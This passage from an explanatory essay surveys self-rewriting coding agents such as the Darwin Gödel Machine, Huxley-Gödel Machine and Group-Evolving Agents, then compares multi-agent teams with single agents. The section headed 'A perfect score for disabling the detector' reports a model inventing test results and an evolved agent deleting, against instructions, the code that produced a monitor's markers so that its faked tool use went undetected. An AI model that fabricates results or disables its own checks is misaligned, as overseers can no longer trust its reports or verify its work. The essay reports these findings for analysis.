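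Both readings fit the data, because an attacker that finds no flaw may be facing a sound opponent or may just be too weak. KataGo looked sound until someone trained a good enough attacker. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's games against humans don't directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. AlphaStar played anonymously, so its opponents had little chance to study it.

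### How far games are from AGI

Only AlphaStar's small experiments directly compare a league with plain self-play in the same game here. KataGo's failures suggest that a league might help in Go too, but they don't show that it would have found the ring. StarCraft players often meet circles of strategies in which each beats the next, whereas the circle in Go was so well hidden that self-play reached superhuman strength without finding it.

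These programs also had an easier job than an AGI building its successor. The rules were fixed, and AlphaGo Zero could use them to simulate the consequences of any move exactly. Each trained network had one narrow skill. AlphaZero used the same learning method for Go, chess and shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and AlphaStar had a separate main agent for each faction. People wrote the learning method, and it stayed the same from the first version to the last. A bad network couldn't rewrite the training process or change how the games were scored.

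Having a clear winner in each game helped most. When an exploiter beats the main agent, it has certainly found a weakness, and the main agent can learn from the loss. An exploiter for an AGI would need an equally reliable way to show that the AGI had done the wrong thing. If a fallible judge decides whether it has, the exploiters will learn to fool the judge as well as to find real flaws, and the main agent will learn from both.

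## Coding agents that rewrite themselves, alone and in populations

Unlike AlphaZero and AlphaStar, a coding agent can edit its own code, because it is a program and its job is to edit programs. Since 2025, researchers have used this to run the most direct experiments so far on single lines of descent and populations. They start with one agent, let it write modified versions of itself, and vary which versions they keep.

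A coding agent consists of a language model and the program around it, which Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the scaffold in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. The scaffold contains the model's instructions, memory and tools, and the logic that determines the next step. In these experiments the language model stays frozen and the agent rewrites only the scaffold. For example, the agent might give itself a tool that changes one line of a file without retyping the whole file. Ren and colleagues note that scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model.

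### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system partly named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) relies on tests instead of proofs. It also keeps an *archive* of earlier versions and can create new ones from any of them, not just the current best.

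The archive starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each round, the DGM picks a parent at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children. An agent that solves a fraction α of its test tasks and has n working children gets the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. Every agent without a perfect score has some chance of being chosen.

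Next, OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and changes its own code to implement it. The modified agent is called the child.

The child then tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents in the main experiment tried 200 in total. The child joins the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it doesn't beat its parent, so this requirement is much easier to meet than AlphaGo Zero's.

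Only 51.3% of new agents in the main experiment could still edit code, so about half failed even this minimal test. At that rate, a single lineage with no testing and no way to restore an earlier version would survive ten replacements about once in 800 attempts. The earlier survival calculation assumed a much lower risk of 1%, although most of the failures in this experiment were easy to detect.

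### From 20% to 50%

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. People had checked that each problem could be solved. To solve one, an agent has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the agent can't see. After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the frozen model, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. OpenHands, an agent designed by people and also built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks.

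The improvements were ordinary engineering. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a single piece of text. It also made several attempts at a task, rejected solutions that changed only the test files, and used another model call to choose the best solution.

On Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks. On the full set it rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%. All scores of this kind can overstate improvement, because the search picks the best of dozens of agents on a few tasks, and the winner is chosen partly because those tasks happened to suit it.

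Some of the gain carried over to other settings. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot, where o3-mini solved the tasks, barely helped other models. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, or about three tasks each.

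### What happens without the archive

Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system. One had no archive and always modified the latest working version. Another kept the archive but had the original agent write every modification, so the better agents' skills were never used to produce the next generation. A third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
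|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Latest working version only | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent writes all modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without an archive gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. It kept a single lineage, in which a new agent replaced the old one only if it could still edit code. This check kept the lineage going but didn't ensure improvement, because an agent that worked badly could pass it and then had to write the next modification.

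A better acceptance test would have closed much of the gap between the single lineage and the archive. A version that always built on the best-scoring agent, a rule close to the one AlphaGo Zero used to replace its champion, recovered about three-fifths of the archive's advantage on SWE-bench and two-thirds on Polyglot. The rest came from letting weaker agents have descendants too. So most of the benefit came from being able to return to the best version, which a single lineage can do by keeping one backup.

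The archive also mattered more than self-improvement in these runs. The score on SWE-bench reached 39.0% with an archive and a fixed agent writing the modifications, and 23.0% with self-improvement but no archive.

The exact gaps warrant caution, partly because the runs did not cost the same. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the version without an archive and the one with a fixed modifier cost about $10,000 each. Some of that difference probably reflects success, because working agents go on to more tests. On Polyglot, the full DGM beat the best-scorer version by only four tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times there, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they didn't repeat the reduced versions. The 12-task gap between the full DGM and the version without an archive is much harder to attribute to chance.

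*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), a secondary analysis of the published figures that did not rerun the system, says they support a "bounded feasibility claim". That seems right for self-improvement in general, but the evidence against keeping only the latest version is stronger.

### A branch that got worse before it got better

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench came from a branch whose score had dropped twice. In round 4, an agent modified itself, and the resulting child scored lower than its parent. The child could still edit code, so it joined the archive and could still be selected as a parent. In round 56, one of its descendants also scored below its parent and stayed in the archive. Further modifications on the branch then produced an agent that outscored all its predecessors.

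Always choosing the highest-scoring agent would have excluded both children. The version without an archive would have built on them, but also on every other low-scoring child that still worked.

Zhang and colleagues see the weaker agents as stepping stones, whose features become useful only after later changes. But some may have been good agents with unlucky test results. On 60 tasks, an agent that solves 40% on average will often score six percentage points too high or too low by chance. The archive helps in either case, because an agent with one low score can still be modified later.

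### A perfect score for disabling the detector

When the log of its earlier work got very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up test results, writing out a command and its output as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and that it had fixed and verified the problem. SWE-bench runs its own tests afterwards, so made-up results don't raise the score, but an agent that relies on them will stop working too early.

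Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for another 150 rounds to see whether it could stop agents from inventing tool use. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. The detector looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they showed that the model was imitating tool use. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for showing no sign of invented tool use and another for using tools every time it called the model.

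One agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as removing invented tool output from the text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then found nothing, and the model could go on inventing results.

The test failed because it depended on evidence that the agent being tested could rewrite. The game programs couldn't rewrite the evidence used to test them. The agent cheated even though the researchers had hidden the checking code, and this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't hide it.

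Competition made the problem worse because the agent that cheated had the highest score. A rule that kept only the top scorer would have dropped the one that hadn't. The archive still contained both agents, but a person had to read the code to tell them apart.

The invented results also show that the agents in an archive can have little independence from one another. The results came from the language model that every agent used, so adding more branches wouldn't have avoided them.

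### Judging a parent by its descendants

The DGM assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The measure that the DGM uses to choose parents had a correlation of only 0.29 with the descendants' best score on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.)

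An agent's score can be misleading. One agent may have gained its points from a narrow trick that leaves nothing to build on, or from luck on a small set of tasks. Another may have reorganised its code to make later changes easier, but not yet solved any more tasks.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) rates an agent together with all its descendants, dividing the number of tasks they have passed by the number they have tried. Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent tries 20 tasks. A passes 12 and its children pass eight each, while B passes nine and its children pass 12 each. A has a better score than B, but A's family has passed 28 of 60 tasks and B's has passed 33, so the HGM would favour B as the next parent.

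Family ratings can also be wrong, especially when a family has tried few tasks, so the HGM uses *Thompson sampling*. For each family, it draws a random success rate from the range that the family's results so far make plausible, and picks the family with the highest draw. A little-tested family has a wide range, so it sometimes gets picked. As the budget runs out, the ranges narrow and the HGM increasingly picks the families with the best records.

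The HGM also separates creating agents from testing them. The DGM runs every working child through a fixed set of tests, whereas the HGM chooses one task at a time and can stop testing a child that keeps failing. The HGM creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, reaches the number of agents. After 800 tests, there are about 55 agents.

The family rating predicted the descendants' best score much better than the DGM's measure did, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the part of the family containing the best descendant to avoid a circular result. These correlations give more weight to families with more tests. Without the weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, at 0.51 against 0.41.

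The effect on final scores was also small. Wang and colleagues gave three systems the same starting agent, the same models and a limit of 800 tests. The third system, from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), always uses the best agent so far as the parent, although its measure of "best" also counts time and cost.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
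| Best agent is always the parent | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| DGM | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| HGM | 56.7% | 30.5% |

On SWE-bench, the HGM leads the DGM by two tasks. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 tasks, which would make the lead there two tasks as well. The best-agent system hit repeated errors on SWE-bench after 45% of its budget, so its 50.0% isn't a fair final score. The systems rank in the same order on both benchmarks, in agreement with the earlier DGM results, but a two-task lead is weak evidence for one selection rule over another. The HGM's saving in computing time is clearer, since it needed 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the DGM, partly because it could create and test agents in parallel.

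In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the HGM raised an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The improved agent also solved 40.1% of unseen tasks from a related benchmark, compared with 34.8% for its first ancestor, so at least part of the improvement was general. A leading human-designed agent with the same model solved 39.6%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under strong assumptions such as repeatable tests, perfect knowledge of a family's prospects would be enough to make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. In a single line, a successor can pass every test, replace its predecessor and still be a dead end. This becomes clear only when its own successors stop improving, and by then a line without an archive has already discarded the alternatives.

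### Groups that share experience

In the DGM and HGM, each branch is isolated, so if an agent on one branch invents a useful tool, an agent on another branch has to invent it again. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limit of biological inheritance need not apply to software.

Group-Evolving Agents (GEA) evolves groups of agents rather than individuals, though the groups in its experiments had only two members. To choose parents, GEA ranks the agents in its archive by score times the square root of novelty and takes the top two. An agent's novelty is how much the set of tasks it solves differs from the sets solved by its four most similar agents.

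Each parent contributes the changes that produced its current code and a failed attempt at a task, with the log and test result. Each parent then studies the combined material, decides what to change and edits its own code, which gives two children. Children that work join the archive.

So GEA is both cooperative and competitive. The agents compete to become parents, and the winners share what they know.

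GEA scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the DGM, and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 68.3%. Weng and colleagues looked at nine tools that had driven the improvements. The best GEA agent had eight of them, and the best DGM agent had five. Other DGM branches had discovered the four that the best DGM agent lacked, but had no way to pass them on.

### Are the comparisons fair?

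Weng and colleagues ran their own version of the DGM, matching much of the set-up to that of their own system. Each run produced 60 agents on SWE-bench and cost about $13,000. Both systems used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two-thirds of the run and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest, with o1 analysing failures throughout. The change of model may explain part of the rise in each system's score, but it doesn't favour either one.

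The headline comparison between GEA's 71.0% and the DGM's 56.7% on SWE-bench probably uses different task sets. Weng and colleagues tested most agents on up to 60 tasks and planned to test the top two on all 500. GEA's score seems to come from the full benchmark, since 71.0% is 355 tasks out of 500 and fits no whole number out of 60. The DGM's score seems to come from only 60 tasks, since 56.7% is 34 out of 60 and fits no whole number out of 500.

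The lower-ranked agents give a better comparison because all their scores are consistent with a 60-task test. GEA's third-best agent solved 63.3% and the DGM's solved 48.3%, a gap of nine tasks. The fifth-best agents solved 58.3% and 45.0%, a gap of eight. GEA's advantage on SWE-bench therefore doesn't depend on the mismatch. The two Polyglot scores are also consistent with a 60-task test, and they differ by 12 tasks.

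Scores from different papers are even harder to compare, as the DGM's own results show.

| System and source | Model solving the tasks | SWE-bench Verified tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | up to 200 | 50.0% |
| DGM, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 60 | 53.3% |
| HGM, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 60 | 56.7% |
| DGM, Weng and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | probably 60 | 56.7% |
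| GEA, Weng and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | probably 500 | 71.0% |

The HGM scored 56.7%, as did the DGM in the GEA experiment, but these scores don't show which method is better because the two used different models. For the same reason, GEA's 71.0% doesn't show that it would beat the HGM.

### Did sharing cause the gain?

Besides sharing between agents, GEA differs from the DGM in how it chooses parents and in giving each parent evidence from two failures instead of one. An agent might do just as well with evidence from two of its own failures.

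*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two possibilities. Its system can show an agent its own attempts at two different tasks, or its own attempt and another branch's attempt at the same task. Both comparisons should help to locate a fault. For example, if an agent fails a task that depends on five parts of its scaffold, any of the five could be at fault. If another agent solved the same task, the parts the two agents share are probably fine, which leaves fewer to check.

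The argument is plausible, but the simulation assumes that comparisons make diagnosis more accurate, then shows that more accurate diagnosis speeds up progress. The system also did well in real coding tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that it scored 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks with a small Qwen model. But the full system uses both kinds of comparison, so the score doesn't show how much sharing between branches helped.

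GEA's repair trials give more direct evidence for sharing. Weng and colleagues put a bug into one agent's scaffold and paired it with a healthy agent. The pair repaired the bug in an average of 1.4 rounds over five trials, while a faulty agent alone took five rounds. Restoring a clean copy from the archive would have been faster still, so sharing is more useful when no clean copy exists and another agent has found the fix.

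The trials don't measure the risk that sharing spreads a flaw, because one partner was always healthy and the bug was visible. GEA's family trees suggest that the risk is real. Its best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, and its five best together drew on only 18. Its top agents therefore have nearly the same ancestors, and a hidden flaw in one ancestor could reach all of them. The DGM's best agent drew on nine earlier agents, and its five best together drew on 16. Its top agents had less ancestry in common, although its isolated branches lacked some useful tools.

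### What the agents could not change

All these results support keeping earlier versions of an agent as well as the latest. The evidence for giving weaker agents descendants is good but based on smaller differences, and the evidence for sharing comes mainly from GEA. None of the experiments compared truly independent populations, since every archive grew from one agent and all its members used the same language models.

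The frozen model also makes the results weaker evidence about an AI building its successor. The DGM's starting agent solved 20% of its SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nearly the same agent solved 40% of a similar set with GPT-5 mini. People had gained 20 percentage points by training a new model, while the DGM gained 30 by rewriting the scaffold for 80 rounds. Training is slower, more expensive and harder to undo, so a bad change to a model could waste much more time and money than one to a scaffold. An archive of large models would also be more expensive to test.

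People wrote the rules for which agents reproduce, and the agents couldn't edit them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later systems might improve these rules too. That could speed up progress, but an agent that had learned to delete a detector's markers might also learn to favour its own descendants. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents can choose which changes to keep without benchmark scores. One reason to try this is that repeated selection on a fixed benchmark may produce agents that suit the benchmark, which is itself flawed.

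Coding is also an unusually favourable domain for self-improvement, because the tests measure the same skill an agent needs to rewrite itself. Even there, the HGM results show only a weak link between how well an agent codes and how well it improves itself. An agent that got better at medicine or law might get no better at improving its own code.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) extends the method to writing papers and mathematical proofs, where an automatic test is harder to build. It evolves reviewers and graders alongside the writers and provers, so it doesn't depend on one fixed test. But a writer and a reviewer that evolve together could converge on the wrong standard. People still write the rule for choosing the final agents.

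## Teams of language-model agents compared with a single agent

Self-rewriting agents can share experience between generations, but each still solves its tasks alone. Agents can also divide one task among themselves, forming a small cooperative network. A team usually uses more computing power than a single agent, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount. Otherwise, the team's higher score may come only from the extra computing power.

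### Five structures on one budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares teams of agents with a single agent across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every structure had the same tools and instructions, and an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

One structure was a single agent. In another, several agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In a coordinated team, one agent divided the work, checked the results and combined them. In a debating team, all the agents read and answered each other. A hybrid was a coordinated team with some direct conversation between agents.

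| Task | One agent | Isolated agents | Coordinated team | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | – |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

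Teams did 0.3% worse than one agent when averaged over all tasks and structures. That average includes a gain of 81% in financial analysis and a loss of 70% in crafting.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting is harder to divide because each step depends on the last. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe and moving the stone into place. A coordinated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

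Agents in a team also use part of their token budget to talk to each other. Coordinated teams averaged 27.7 turns per attempt, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, so they had about 170 tokens per turn instead of about 670.

The most robust pattern is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. One exception is that debating teams gained a little on office tasks, where one agent already solved 63%. If the pattern holds, better models will make teams less useful on today's tasks, but there will still be harder tasks on which one agent mostly fails.

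Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those combinations came from the same six benchmarks, so the formula may do worse on new kinds of task. Software repair and command-line work had only 20 tasks per combination, so each score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The budget of 4,800 tokens is only several pages of text, and a larger one would leave more room for coordination.

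### What a coordinator catches

Kim and colleagues' best-known measure of error amplification is an estimate, based on token use, of the extra work that coordination failures create, not a count of wrong answers. It is 17.2-fold for isolated agents, 7.8-fold for debating teams and 4.4-fold for coordinated teams, but teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. The meaning of the 17.2 figure is also unclear, because isolated agents don't coordinate and Kim and colleagues counted no coordination failures among them.

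Teams that used a coordinator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while isolated agents made 4.6% more. Coordinators were especially good at catching omissions, where an agent ignores something it established earlier. The omission rate was 8.3% in coordinated teams, compared with 24.1% among isolated agents.

The isolated agents varied, as a population would, but nobody compared their answers or threw out the bad ones. Without that selection they weren't competing, so this result doesn't count against competing populations.

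A coordinator provides a check, but it is also a single point of failure, because every member does the wrong work if the coordinator misreads the task. The coordinator may not have to be the strongest member. In a smaller test on web research, an Anthropic team with a weak coordinator and strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% when every member was strong.

### Why copies add little

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for why a single agent is hard to beat. It compares an agent that has the full context C with one that has only a message M, which another agent wrote from C. M can lose information from C but can't add any. The first agent could write M itself and continue from there, so it can work out anything the second can. Therefore, if P(C) and P(M) are the lowest achievable error rates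 in the two cases, P(C) ≤ P(M).

On questions that require chaining several facts together, a single agent with 500 tokens of thinking answered 39.0% correctly on average, and the best kind of team, a debate, answered 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the debate answered 37.0% correctly and the single agent 29.0%, but 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning in either arrangement.

The argument assumes that an agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, so a team that filters the material may do better. The argument also assumes that everything in M comes from C. A model with different training may know something that isn't in C, so the argument applies much better to copies of one model than to a mixed team.

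*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of identical agents stop improving at about four members. Sixteen identical agents voting together scored 65.3% on average, while two agents with different models and different assigned roles scored 67.7%. When agents differed only in their roles, it took eight to match the sixteen identical ones. Part of the gain from diversity may arise because the score for identical agents averages three models of unequal quality. The experiments also used only small models.

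Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, turn this into a formula. If N agents' answers have a correlation of ρ, the team is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ = 0.5, 30 agents are worth fewer than two. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, copies of one small model had a correlation of about 0.97 before they had exchanged a word, which makes 30 of them worth 1.03.

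The debates helped mainly because they made agents look at the question again. Rereading its own earlier answer improved an agent's accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and accuracy after a debate differed from accuracy after rereading by at most three points. On free-form mathematics, reading answers to unrelated questions worked about as well as rereading. Of the changes tested, only mixing model families raised the limit on a team's effective size.

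Larger teams can also perform worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance typically rises and then falls as agents are added, and that a Llama model's accuracy on logical reasoning fell by 27% when the number of agents rose from one to eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measures token use instead of accuracy, and reports that teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent.

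But diversity doesn't always make up for adding weaker models. When Kim and colleagues tested teams on web research, coordinated teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model. Mixed debating teams gained two points, mostly because of their stronger members.

### A proof that specialists win

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, argue that a system of specialists must eventually beat a single model. They assume that real tasks fall into K separate families, and that an input may have a very large number of dimensions, D, but only a few, d, matter within a family. They also assume that a router almost always sends each input to the right specialist.

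Under these assumptions, a single model trained on N examples has an error of roughly N^(−1/D), and the specialists together have an error of roughly K × N^(−1/d). Halving the error requires 2^D times as much data for the single model and 2^d times as much for the specialists. With D = 20 and d = 5, those factors are about a million and 32.

The comparison favours the specialists because they are given the structure of the problem, while the single model has to learn as if there were none. A large neural network might discover the families on its own and use different parts of itself for each. Some language models are designed this way, with a router that activates a few "experts" for each token. Liao and colleagues accept that such a model fits their routing theory, so their proof supports specialisation, whether in a team or inside one model.

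They also consider imperfect routing, and conclude that the total error first falls and then rises as the number of specialists, K, grows. Their formula as written doesn't show this, because the term they say falls as K grows is proportional to K. That term would fall only if dividing the tasks more finely also made each one simpler, which is plausible but needs a separate assumption.

The proof then extends to agents that pass work to one another, where the result depends on how strongly each agent's errors affect the next agent. If every link in a chain of ten agents makes an incoming error 1.5 times as large, a mistake by the first agent is 38 times as large at the end. The theorem requires only that the total magnification be finite, so a team could meet that condition and still be useless with any realistic amount of data. Liao and colleagues blame poorly designed connections between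 agents for many of the failures of current teams.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that some real tasks split up in the way the proof requires and others don't. An AGI has to handle both kinds, so it needs to recognise which tasks to divide, and how, before any specialist starts work. The proof assumes the router can already do this, but this ability may be a large part of general intelligence.

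### The case for a diverse team

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, make a different argument for teams, based on research about scientific communities. Difficult problems have many approaches that look promising but lead nowhere. Researchers who think differently get stuck in different places, so together they explore more possibilities and are slower to settle on a wrong one. Some can also pursue unlikely ideas while others stay close to the evidence, and it is hard for one researcher to do both at once.

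Singer and Garzino Demo want AIs to differ by more than random variation or assigned roles. A model that criticises its own answer will usually have the same gaps in its knowledge as when it wrote the answer, whereas models with different training data or architectures are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also want rivalry, in a community of AIs that rewards members for diverging. They expect coordination to take AIs little computing power, often a negligible amount, which looks optimistic given Kim and colleagues' results.

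Part of the case for teams rests on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, from *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). Hong and Page simulated a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random score. Each problem solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12. It moved whenever one of its steps led to a higher score and stopped when none did. In a group, each member started where the previous one had stopped. Ten solvers chosen at random tended to beat the ten that did best alone, because the best ones were similar and got stuck in the same places.

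Suppose, for example, that solver X gets stuck only at a solution worth 90 points, and solver Y only at one worth 70. X is better alone, but two copies of X can still get stuck at 90. X and Y together always reach the best solution, because each can improve on the solution where the other gets stuck.

The theorem generalises this. It assumes that no solver always finds the best solution alone, and that whenever one is stuck, some other solver in the pool can improve on its result. Under these assumptions, if the pool and the groups are large enough, a randomly chosen group almost certainly beats an equally large group of the best individual solvers.

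The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. In a large enough pool, the top solvers are all copies of the single best one, while a large enough random group contains every kind of solver. The theorem already assumes that these different solvers can't all be stuck at once. Thompson also attributed the simulation's result to randomness, not diversity, but Singer disputed this in a 2019 paper.

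Thompson is right that the theorem has little bearing on human committees, whose members aren't clones. But a company that runs thousands of copies of its best model has almost exactly the group of clones that the theorem describes. A bigger problem with applying the theorem to AI is its assumption that every member can tell without error which of two solutions is better.

### Two treatments and early bad luck

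Diversity can also disappear once a group starts sharing results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with models in which researchers learn from their own and their neighbours' results and always use whichever of two methods looks better so far.

Suppose an old treatment is known to work for 50% of patients. A new one works for 60%, but nobody knows this yet. Doctors A, B and C each try the new treatment on ten patients, and three, four and seven of them recover. If the doctors share all their results, they each see 14 recoveries out of 30, which is less than half. All three go back to the old treatment, so they get no more evidence about the new one and never discover that it is better. There is about a 10% chance that fewer than 15 of the 30 patients recover.

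Now suppose A and C each exchange results only with B. C sees 11 recoveries out of 20 and continues with the new treatment. If six of every ten new patients recover, B has seen 26 recoveries out of 50 after two more rounds and returns to it. A eventually does the same after seeing B's later results.

Limited communication saved the better treatment here only because C's early results were good, and the group took much longer to agree. Zollman found the same trade-off, with fully connected groups agreeing faster but more often being wrong. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that the benefit of limited communication depends heavily on the model's settings. It is largest when the group is small and the two methods are hard to tell apart.

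Singer and Garzino Demo give a real example. In 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers, and research on the idea nearly stopped. A few dissenters kept pursuing it, and decisive evidence for it appeared in 1984.

A cooperative network of AIs can send every result to every member at once, so it is especially vulnerable to this kind of error. But the doctors went wrong because they all acted on the shared results in the same way. A network could share every result and still assign some members to keep testing the option that looks worse, much as an archive of coding agents keeps weaker versions so that new ones can be built from them.

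### How often models make the same mistake

Voting and competition both work best when agents make different mistakes. Three voters who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

Language models are often close to the second case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the group had no way to recognise it. Hong and Page's theorem assumes that a group has this ability.

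Models share some mistakes because the test questions are flawed. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If they had guessed among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one, but on seven questions at least 36 models chose the same wrong option. At least some of this agreement arose from flawed questions.

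Choosing models from different companies should reduce shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture. It also found a higher correlation among more accurate models. One benign explanation is that some wrong answers are nearly right, so more accurate models tend to give them. But if the trend continues, rival systems will offer less protection against shared flaws as they approach AGI. Competition would also work less well, because an AI judge tends to approve mistakes it would make itself.

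### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist uses competition within a team of agents to try to identify the best ideas. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues describe it in *Towards an AI Co-Scientist* (2025). A scientist sets a research goal, and agents built on Gemini 2.0 propose and review hypotheses. A ranking agent then compares the hypotheses in pairs, with simulated debates between the leading ones, and gives each an Elo rating.

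Another agent combines and refines the leading hypotheses. It enters its versions in the tournament alongside the originals, so a bad revision can't replace a good hypothesis. The system also gives the other agents a summary of the criticisms that recur in the debates. The agents all work towards the same goal, even though their hypotheses compete.

Higher-rated answers tended to be more accurate on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with known solutions, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. On open research questions, ratings rose as the system used more computing power, but only the system itself judged the results. Because the same model proposed and ranked the hypotheses, it could give a flawed hypothesis a high rating by making the same error in both roles.

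Laboratory tests provided a more independent check. Several drugs that the system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited cancer cells in a dish. The system also proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. This matched a research team's unpublished result, although the team's earlier papers had already suggested part of it. These results don't isolate the effect of the tournament, because the system also used far more computing power than a single query to the same model, and scientists chose which of its drug suggestions to test.

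## Markets and networks of AI programs, from the Hayek machine to OmegaHive

The AI co-scientist ranks hypotheses with a judge that can make the same mistakes as the agents that wrote them. A market can rank its members without a central judge if they pay each other for useful work and go bankrupt when they overpay. Hanson expected rival projects that trade to outpace one that works in secret. Competing parts of a single system can also trade with each other and together solve problems that none could solve alone.

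### An auction between small programs

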